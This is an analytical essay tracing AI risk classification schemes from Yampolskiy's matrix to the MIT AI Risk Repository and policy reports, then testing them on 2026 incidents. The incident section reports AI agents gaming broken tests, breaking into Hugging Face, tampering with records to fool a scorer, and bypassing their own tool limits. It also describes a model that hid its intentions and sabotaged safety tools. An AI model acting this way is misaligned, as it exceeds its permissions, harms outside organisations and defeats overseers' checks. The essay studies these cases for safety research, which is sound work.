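Clarke and Whittlestone accepted that some cases are purely structural. One is a gradual loss of control to AI through competition, much like Sotala's gradual takeover. Byrnes gave another in reply to Krueger. Two countries at war each tell an AI to help them win, both AIs do as they are told, and everyone dies in the fighting, though the countries need not be especially wicked. Byrnes therefore agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case, though he wanted to keep both words.

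Clarke later went further in a comment on the post, writing that when something goes wrong, the cause can be malintent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a case misuse if it is mostly malintent, an accident if mostly incompetence and structural if mostly incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means, and Clarke thought sorting cases this way added confusion.

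That view is reasonable for someone investigating a single disaster, who can describe all the causes. It is less helpful to someone who has to organise hundreds of risks, publish statistics about them or divide them between government departments. That person has to either choose one category for each case or allow several and accept that the totals will exceed 100 percent.

Some later writers kept the general idea but divided accidents differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has separate categories for organisations that fail to prevent accidents and for AIs that escape control, alongside malicious use and the AI race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has misuse, misalignment and systemic risks as its main categories, and discusses accidents in another chapter, along with race dynamics and indifference. Both treat careless organisations separately from AIs that pursue the wrong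 goal, whereas the term "accident" had covered the two together.

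## 2019 to 2026: who used the older schemes, and why they did not become the standard

Yampolskiy's matrix, which sorts dangerous AI by cause and time, had the most visible influence of the early schemes on later classifications. But the researchers who adopted it changed its categories, and some later work uses its ideas without naming him. The main policy reports use divisions much closer to accidents, misuse and structure.

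### What the citation counts show

Slattery and colleagues run the AI Risk Repository, a database of published AI risks, from MIT. When they checked citation counts on 21 November 2025, the most cited document in the database was *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models* (2021), by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind.

| Paper | Citations | Citations per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (2021) | 1,106 | 277 |
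| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) | 225 | 113 |
| Everitt and colleagues (2018) | 164 | 23 |
| Yampolskiy (2016) | 138 | 15 |

Yampolskiy's paper ranked seventeenth and had the fewest citations per year of the twenty most cited documents. It had ranked fifth, with 116 citations, when Slattery and colleagues were choosing a scheme to build on, but newer papers, many of them about language models, then overtook it. Recent papers tend to collect more citations per year because far more people now write about AI, so the table doesn't prove that the matrix had little influence in earlier years. The table also covers only works in the repository, which leaves out Sotala, Barrett and Baum, and Turchin and Denkenberger.

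Some citations of the older schemes are only passing mentions. Chin describes the matrix in one sentence and Turchin and Denkenberger's table in another, then sets out seven new dimensions. Two of these, intent and who or what causes the harm, overlap with Yampolskiy's causes, but none covers whether a danger arises before or after deployment.

Some researchers credit Yampolskiy with a different scheme. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) write that he classified risks by entity, intentionality and timing, but his matrix has only two axes, time and cause. Slattery and colleagues made the three-axis version from it, as Rao and colleagues' own description of the repository suggests. By 2025, then, at least some researchers knew the matrix mainly through its adaptation.

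### How "environment" came to include races

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made more use of the matrix in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Citing Yampolskiy, they divide the causes of AI catastrophe into intentional, "environmental/structural", accidental and internal, and give each its own category. The names of the four causes match the columns of his matrix, but the contents often differ.

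| Yampolskiy's cause | One of his examples | Category in 2023 | One of the 2023 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A hacker flips a sign in an AI's goal | Malicious use | Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen |
| Environment | A cosmic ray changes a bit of memory | AI race | Companies put profits before safety to keep up with rivals |
| By mistake | The makers choose goals that conflict with human values | Organisational risks | A company accidentally leaks its AI |
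| Independently | An AI improves itself and drops its rules | Rogue AIs | An AI pursues a flawed goal to an extreme |

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the word "environment" but joined it to "structural" and used it for competition. The new meaning is natural, because a company's rivals are part of its environment in the everyday sense. But in the work they cite, the environment category covers things like cosmic rays and messages from aliens, not races.

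The internal category changed too. In 2015, an AI that pursues a flawed goal would usually have gone under "by mistake", because its makers chose the goal. Hendrycks and colleagues put it with rogue AIs, which leaves the accidental category for organisational failures, such as weak security or ignoring employees' warnings. This arguably helps anyone looking for a remedy, since an audit can find weak security but may not reveal what an AI is trying to do.

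They also dropped the time axis, which reduced eight categories to four and avoided disputes about how to classify flaws that arise before release but do harm afterwards. They handle overlaps by describing how one category leads to another. In one example, a race pushes a company to spend less on information security, its AI leaks, and someone malicious uses it.

### The MIT repository

The repository uses the matrix most systematically. Slattery and colleagues started with 17,288 records from database searches, citation tracing and experts, and narrowed them to 43 documents. They later added recommended documents, bringing the total to 74, and extracted 1,725 risks from the full set.

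They needed two classifications because some documents explained how a risk arises, while others listed harms such as discrimination or fraud. The team adapted a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues for harms, and for causes they adapted Yampolskiy's, which they considered simple, comprehensive, clearly defined and well cited. They name his paper as the starting point in their article, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026, and reproduce the matrix and explain the changes in its supplement.

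The new version classifies risks by who or what causes them, whether the outcome is intended, and when the risk occurs. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so the team took it to mean use by customers and not only by developers. They first replaced his "cause" with "actor". One reviewer objected that this confuses agents with tools, since people kill with guns but a gun is not an actor, and the team changed the word to "entity".

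Each question also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Of the 1,725 risks, 1,480 contained enough information to classify.

| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | AI 42%, people 38%, other 20% |
| Is the outcome intended? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other 30% |
| When does the risk occur? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

Half of the cells in Yampolskiy's scheme are for dangers that arise before deployment, but only 13 percent of the risks were classified as arising then. That is a share of the entries in published lists, not of the total danger, so a document that divides fraud into ten kinds adds ten entries, however likely or harmful each kind is. The coders also followed each document's own description. If a document describes a biased hiring program in terms of the applicants it rejects, the risk will seem to arise after deployment,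 even though the bias came from the training data.

The most common combination, with 18 percent of the risks, is a person deliberately causing harm after deployment. These risks fit cell b of the matrix fairly well. The next most common combination, with 14 percent, is an AI unintentionally causing harm after deployment. Slattery and colleagues initially matched it to cell h, but Yampolskiy's definition of that column requires the AI to modify itself, and a chatbot can give false information without doing so.

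Yampolskiy's matrix has a place for every cause but mentions few of the harms. The classification by harm has 24 subdomains, and the average document covers eight of them. Yampolskiy's paper covers four: security weaknesses, fraud and manipulation, AI pursuing its own goals, and lack of capability or robustness. The coders may have undercounted, because they gave the paper no mark for weapons even though cell a of the matrix includes military drones.

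### What the repository leaves out

Only four of the 74 documents date from before 2019. They are Yampolskiy's paper, the review by Everitt and colleagues, a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues, and a 2018 report by the insurer Allianz.

The selection rules explain why some older schemes are missing. Slattery and colleagues excluded book chapters, including Sotala's from 2018 and Yudkowsky's earlier one, because trial searches suggested that chapters would add many results but few relevant ones. They also excluded works about a single category of risk, which probably rules out Barrett and Baum, whose tree deals only with superintelligence.

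The absence of Turchin and Denkenberger's article from the 74 documents is harder to explain, because it appeared in a journal and covers many kinds of AI risk. The team gives no reason. The search may have missed the article because it required "framework", "review" or a form of "taxonomy" in the title, abstract or keywords, and Turchin and Denkenberger called their scheme a "classification". But the team also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, so it could have found the article in other ways.

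Rao and colleagues extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the documentation that developers publish with their AI models. They used the repository's classification of harms, but not its causal questions, to compare these risks with those in the repository and with reported incidents.

As a test, they had a language model sort the repository's own risks into the seven main groups of harms, and it agreed with the human coders 83 percent of the time. Some of the disagreements came from real ambiguities, such as the risk that somebody uses an ideal system for a purpose its creators did not intend. The language model put this risk under misuse, while the human coders put it under failures of AI systems. The boundary between accidents and misuse therefore remains a problem even in a scheme with many more categories.

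### Classifying loans and lessons in India

Researchers soon applied the causal questions to subjects far from superintelligence. In *ASTRA*, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) describe a database of AI risks in Indian education and lending. They classify causes by timing, entity and intent, and they took some of their terms from the MIT repository but do not mention Yampolskiy.

Their version divides time into development, deployment and usage. If a lending program learns from the records of upper-caste borrowers and then rejects other applicants, the fault comes from development. If a school launches a teaching program that needs a faster internet connection than the village has, the problem arises at deployment. A student who copies the program's wrong answers without checking them creates a risk during usage. Yampolskiy's scheme would put both the school's mistake and the student's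 in its post-deployment row.

Aggarwal and colleagues include a case in the database if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce the risk. Malicious fake videos qualify because developers could add safeguards, but an autonomous weapon that an army deliberately uses as designed does not. This test fits awkwardly with the causal questions, because Aggarwal and colleagues include fake videos by tracing them to missing safeguards, yet hold the user responsible under "entity".

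The scheme for India excludes superintelligence that escapes human control and AI that pursues a badly specified goal without limit, on the grounds that such dangers are speculative in India's present circumstances. Yampolskiy devised his questions partly for superhuman machines, but the scheme uses them to help classify loan refusals.

The questions also proved hard to apply to risks in general. Aggarwal and colleagues left them out of the summary that covers all fields because the answers depend on the field. Caste bias in lending, for instance, might come from old credit records, while caste bias in a school might come from a teacher who uses a chatbot to write insults. Both risks belong to the same category, but they differ in timing, entity and intent.

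### Textbooks and safety researchers

Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote *The AI Risk Spectrum* as a chapter of the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook. They sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks in order to identify "intervention points", and mention the MIT repository's questions as another way to look at the subject. They warn that most real risks will involve a combination of causes.

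Many of the older ideas appear in the chapter under these newer headings. The treacherous turn and self-improvement each have a section under misalignment. Grey and Segerie explain severity with a later version of Bostrom's grid, which ranges from imperceptible harm to one person up to crushing harm across all future generations. They cover s-risks only in an optional note. A student can therefore learn most of the early concepts without learning about the schemes that first organised them.

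Turchin also noted that his classification described the outward behavior of AI systems, such as two AIs going to war, while a list of AI failures by other safety researchers described faults inside the systems. A list of internal faults is easier for an engineer to use. Two AIs might go to war because of a bug, incompatible goals or orders from their owners, so knowing that a war is possible does not tell the engineer what to repair.

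### Policy reports and company rules

The 2019 scheme is much easier to recognise in policy than its predecessors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole into four groups.

| 2019 triad | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* |
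|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Accident | Malfunctions | Misalignment; mistakes |
| Structure | Systemic risks | Structural risks |

The matches are close but not exact. The international report's section on systemic risks covers the effects of AI on jobs and human autonomy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were also concerned with how society affects AI, such as when competition makes developers careless. None of the report's headings mentions competition.

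Malicious use takes up 26 of the report's roughly 51 pages on risks, and loss of control, the main concern of most early writers, takes up eight. Yampolskiy had complained in 2015 that researchers paid too little attention to malice. That is no longer true, at least in this report, although most of the section on malicious use is about people using AI for harm, and he was especially worried about people who build harmful AI.

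DeepMind's version divides accidents into misalignment, where the AI has the wrong goals, and honest mistakes. The paper concentrates on technical measures against misuse and misalignment. Developers would limit misuse by identifying dangerous abilities and restricting access to them. They would address misalignment by trying to train the AI well, but also by monitoring it and limiting its access in case the training fails. The paper lists structural risks but does not offer the same kind of technical plan for them.

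Some of the rules that companies follow list specific dangers instead of sorting risks by cause. Chin describes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The safety policies of leading AI companies generally require tests for dangerous abilities in similar areas. It is easier for a company to test whether its model helps people make a weapon than whether somebody will want to make one. The division into accidents, misuse and structure has therefore become a common way to explain AI risk, though companies also use other categories to manage it.

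### Why the older schemes did not spread

The best-supported explanation is that people wanted categories that suggest remedies. Grey and Segerie give this as their reason for sorting risks by cause. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes separate measures for each of its categories, such as audits for careless organisations and international coordination for AI races. The DeepMind paper takes a similar approach.

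But this cannot be the whole explanation. Barrett and Baum attached safeguards to the branches of their tree, and Turchin and Denkenberger chose their columns partly to show whom to restrain, yet neither scheme became common. It may also matter that different people can work on accidents, misuse and structure. An organisation can ask its engineers to prevent accidents, its security staff to prevent misuse and its policy staff to deal with competition, whereas a tree with dozens of branches offers no such simple way to divide the work. This second explanation is conjecture, since none of the writers gives it.

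Some evidence also suggests that people prefer a small number of categories. Of the twelve overviews of catastrophic or existential AI risk that Chin describes, ten have between two and four main groups and the other two have six. By comparison, Turchin and Denkenberger's table has 80 cells, and Sotala's options produce 648 combinations. Size is a less convincing explanation of why the matrix did not become the standard, because it has only eight cells. Slattery and colleagues chose the matrix partly because it was simple, then turned it into a scheme with 27 possible combinations, which may suit a searchable database but be too many for a speech to officials.

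There is only weak evidence that strange examples may have put readers off. Aggarwal and colleagues did exclude superintelligence as speculative, but Slattery and colleagues added an "other" option partly because a document in their collection mentioned aliens. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the example of cosmic rays with races. Later writers could keep a scheme and change its examples, so the examples alone are unlikely to have stopped it from spreading.

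Another possible explanation is that the older schemes suited machines with programmed goals better than systems that learn from data. The pair of accidents and misuse cannot have become popular because of language models, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe already called it a prevailing approach in February 2019, before such models were prominent. Machine learning in general might have helped, since Amodei and colleagues wrote their 2016 paper on accidents for people who built learning systems, but this is conjecture.

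The time axis is hard to apply to modern development because companies release a model, monitor it, retrain it and release it again. The same fault can therefore arise after one release and before the next. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this problem but keep the axis.

Place of publication only partly explains which schemes spread. The MIT repository left out Sotala's chapter because it excludes book chapters. It also excludes commentaries, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay is not among its 74 documents, yet the essay's ideas spread. Turchin and Denkenberger's article appeared in a journal but had less visible influence on the main reports. Personal contacts may have mattered more. Dafoe co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious use with 25 others, which connected him to many people in the field. But Yampolskiy also co-wrote that report, and those connections were not enough to make his matrix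 the standard.

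## 2023 to 2026: the older categories tested on real events

A scheme can sort events well even if few people adopt it. The early writers could test their categories only on imagined catastrophes and small failures of narrow programs. By 2026, companies were running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and some of these agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Four events from July to October of that year allow a more realistic test.

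### The events

In July, OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them apart, but some found a way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

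The trouble began with broken test questions. The test's developers estimate that nobody can solve 30 to 40 percent of the test's questions in the way the instructions require, which gives an agent a reason to look for ways to cheat. The agents soon worked out the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face's computers mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

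In October, Anthropic reported milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its language model, Claude, had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which a small Claude model told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

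The tasks in these cases were mostly ordinary, such as searching the web or filling in forms. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says that Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence". When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but also that its customers give Claude unclear tasks every day.

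People planned the other two events. In one, hackers who stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October hijacked an AI tool.

Also in October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two propaganda campaigns that used its chatbot, ChatGPT. Antoniuk (2026) summarises both in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Russians ran a false research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents. The centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications.

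### Where the events fit

| Event | Yampolskiy's matrix | Turchin and Denkenberger's columns | Sotala's options | 2019 triad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | By mistake (c or d), because of broken tests and unwanted behavior; h mentions dangerous groups of AIs | Non-aligned AI, because the agents ignored their limits; interacting agents, because they worked as a group | Several AIs with skill in cyberwarfare; escape through a technical weakness | Accident, because OpenAI did not intend it |
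| Claude's actions on websites | By mistake: c if the fault lies in Claude's design, d if it lies in the instructions | AI's errors; human error, because some instructions were unclear | Release, because its makers trusted it with internet access; escape, because it got round limits | Accident, because Anthropic did not intend it |
| Binance theft | On purpose (b), because hackers took over a working system; c if its makers had protected it badly | Human terror, which includes hackers and states; human error if the tool had poor protection | None, because people stayed in control | Misuse by the thieves; accident if careless design let them in |
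| Influence campaigns | On purpose (b), because people gave a working system harmful orders | Human terror; AI that serves malevolent people; AI that is only a tool | None, because people stayed in control | Misuse; structure if rivalry between states keeps producing such campaigns |

All four events fit into both the matrix and the triad, but several fit in more than one place. This is hard to avoid in a case like the Binance theft, where the thieves acted on purpose but somebody may also have left the tool poorly protected. A company that records the theft only as misuse might concentrate on catching the thieves and leave the tool as it was.

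Sotala's options fit the Hugging Face break-in surprisingly well for a scheme from 2018, except that the agents had neither a decisive nor a major strategic advantage. The options do not fit the theft or the propaganda, because Sotala asked how an AI could become powerful and free to act. In those two events, the AI gained no freedom and only did what the wrong people told it to do.

Turchin and Denkenberger's rows are harder to apply than their columns. The agents could handle many kinds of task, so they were more general than the game-playing programs and self-driving cars of the lowest level. But the rows from human-level AI upwards are for AI that is improving itself, and nothing in METR's account suggests that these agents were. A short passage in the article describes systems like those of 2026 better than any of the rows do. It covers human-level AI that does not improve itself, including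 a version built mainly from neural networks.

### Harm before release

The Hugging Face break-in does not fit neatly into either of Yampolskiy's rows. About 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, although OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test. If we classified the 700 agents individually by whether their model was on sale, about 665 would go in the upper row and 35 in the lower. Yet they all had the same kind of task, used the same message board and attacked the same company.

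Claude's actions raise a similar problem. When an Anthropic employee asks Claude to collect data from a website, the employee is using it much as a customer would. Slattery and colleagues defined deployment as use by customers, so the same mistake by Claude would fall into a different category depending on whether an employee or a customer made the request.

Internet access mattered more than the release date in both events. Yampolskiy touched on this with his example of hackers who free an unsafe AI from a laboratory, but in 2026 no outsider had to let the AI out. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring, which works equally well for released and unreleased models. A time axis would therefore be more useful if it recorded when a system could first affect people outside the company.

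### What the early writers foresaw

The Binance theft closely fits the matrix. Yampolskiy wrote that hackers would probably try to take over intelligent systems "to extract some direct benefit", and the theft bears this out. He also expected AI to automate practically every crime eventually, but one hijacked tool is poor evidence for that.

Several writers also expected AI to be good at attacking computers. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that a program without general intelligence might be better than any person at finding flaws in software or writing deceptive emails, and Sotala listed cyberwarfare among the abilities that could make an AI dangerous. They were right about the ability, but Turchin and Denkenberger mostly imagined it in a virus that somebody had released, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were general-purpose systems being tested.

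The break-in also recalls Yampolskiy's remark that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe. METR found that the group reached goals that single agents of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in. They did so to help their peers, though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain this behaviour.

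But many members of this group were already trying to cheat when they found one another. The event is therefore weaker evidence that safe AIs become dangerous together than that AIs can do more damage as a group. METR's account also has a weakness, because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

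In their column for interacting agents, Turchin and Denkenberger predicted arms races and similar failures to cooperate. The agents at OpenAI caused a different problem by cooperating very well. They divided up the work, asked one another to stop when their experiments clashed, and recruited volunteers. Trust and communication, which are standard remedies for an arms race, made the attack possible.

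Some of the agents' behavior resembled a treacherous turn. At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent succeeded in small tests. In the cases METR examined, however, the aim was to pass a test by misleading the automated scorer, not people. This is closer to the cheating program of 1982 on Yampolskiy's timeline than to Bostrom's treacherous AI, whose goal is control.

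The influence campaigns roughly match Turchin and Denkenberger's example of election interference, since some of the Russian work seemed meant to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The campaigns' known effects were much smaller than the civil wars in that example. Some false claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. The Iranians' social media comments got few likes or replies, although one publication that carried their articles had nearly two million followers on Facebook.

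None of the older schemes records how much the AI contributed. OpenAI said that the campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, and that their operators had "used AI to make some of the workflows easier". The fake research centre's employees wrote much of its material themselves. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the Russians also used ChatGPT to update their bosses. The AI Incident Database's editors ask whether a harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. That question would separate these campaigns from the Hugging Face break-in more clearly than any category in the table above.

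### What four cases can test

Four events are too few to show that a scheme is complete. If a scheme had no place for one event in five, four events chosen at random would still all fit 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). These four were also not a random sample, since they all happened within four months, were made public by companies or reporters, and took place largely on the internet. They also do not show how common each kind of event is, and even the incident databases cannot show that.

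A good fit is weak evidence when a category is very broad. Almost any unintended harm can count as an accident, so the triad was almost certain to fit the first two events. A poor fit is stronger evidence, but only if the scheme was meant to cover the event. All four events are far too small to meet the thresholds for catastrophe set by Sotala and by Turchin and Denkenberger.

These events test Yampolskiy's matrix most fairly, because it covers dangerous AI of any kind, regardless of how bad the results are. The agents would fall in the same cells if they had shut down a country's hospitals instead of searching Hugging Face for clues. For the other early schemes, the events can test only parts of a path to catastrophe, such as whether agents can get past their limits, and not whether an AI that did so could take over the world.

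### Possible gaps

None of the four events involves a biased decision or a person who relies too heavily on a chatbot, so we can't use them to test whether the older schemes cover such harms. The texts themselves seem to omit four subjects: behavior that an AI learns in training although nobody chose it as a goal, unfairness and loss of privacy, dependence on chatbots, and the concentration of power. The early writers neglected some of these much less than others.

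#### Learned behavior

The older schemes usually described an AI whose makers wrote down its goal and got it wrong. In 2026, companies train a model on huge numbers of examples and tasks, and it may pick up habits that nobody wanted. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment on a model trained in real programming environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. In September 2026, Anthropic examined an earlier set of security incidents and found two recurring faults in Claude: it tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it pursued its tasks recklessly.

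The early writers knew that learning could go wrong. Yudkowsky's story about the tanks is an example, and Yampolskiy wrote that an AI with bad examples could turn out "like a human raised by wolves". Yampolskiy put that case under "independently", and he put an unwanted drive for independence or dominance, which a design mistake could cause, under "by mistake". Neither category separates learned habits from other faults. The distinction matters because engineers can rewrite a badly written goal, but to remove a habit such as recklessness they first have to find out what in the training produced it.

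According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigators of serious incidents to identify the "motives" behind an AI's misbehavior and trace them to the conditions of its training and use. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so its report is least informative about the cause that the older schemes also describe least well.

#### Unfairness and privacy

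Yampolskiy mentions privacy in only one clause of his paper, in a list of crimes that a malicious program might commit. He mentions credit histories and social security payments only as examples of important things that software controls, not as cases where a program might treat some applicants unfairly. He never discusses a biased lending program, though one would fit in cell c of the matrix.

Turchin and Denkenberger came closest to discussing discrimination when they described an AI that misunderstands whom it should count as human. It might count only white men, for example, or it might include animals and computers. They feared that such an AI could wipe out humanity if it saw us as a threat to future non-human civilisations. They left out everyday discrimination, such as an unfairly rejected loan, because they covered only risks that could end civilisation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had a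 wider scope and mentioned both algorithmic bias and the erosion of privacy.

#### Dependence on chatbots

Yampolskiy wrote about addiction in machines, which he thought might become addicted to their own rewards. Turchin and Denkenberger feared that social networks, robot companions, games and designer drugs could draw people away from normal life, and called Facebook's AI-driven news feed a mild existing example. They also thought that a computer virus might manipulate people into suicide, and cited an online game that had allegedly caused the deaths of 130 Russian teenagers.

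They were therefore close to the subject, but they did not describe a chatbot that somebody trusts for comfort or advice and whose maker wants it to be helpful. Addiction matters in their article as a route to extinction, so people who become isolated or follow bad medical advice would not count, however many there were. The employees Sotala describes, who dare not contradict their AI adviser, also depend on a machine, but they fear for their jobs and have no emotional attachment to it.

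#### Concentration of power

The early writers covered the concentration of power through AI well. Bostrom's 2002 list included a small group that uses a superintelligence to rule the world, and Sotala described a company that becomes too powerful for society to stop. Turchin and Denkenberger discussed killer drones that suppress dissent, narrow AI that strengthens the secret service of a nuclear superpower, and a worldwide surveillance system they called "computer totalitarianism". They warned that a government might unite the world by force while promising to protect it from other dangers, including more advanced AI. The result could be a dictatorship, and a fragile one, because very complex societies often collapse.

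The subject is nevertheless hard to find in their table. There is no cell for the surveillance state, and the example of a decisive advantage through narrow AI is in the column for people who take risks for personal gain. The surveillance state is no easier to classify with the matrix, because a surveillance system that reliably reports a government's critics may have no fault to classify.
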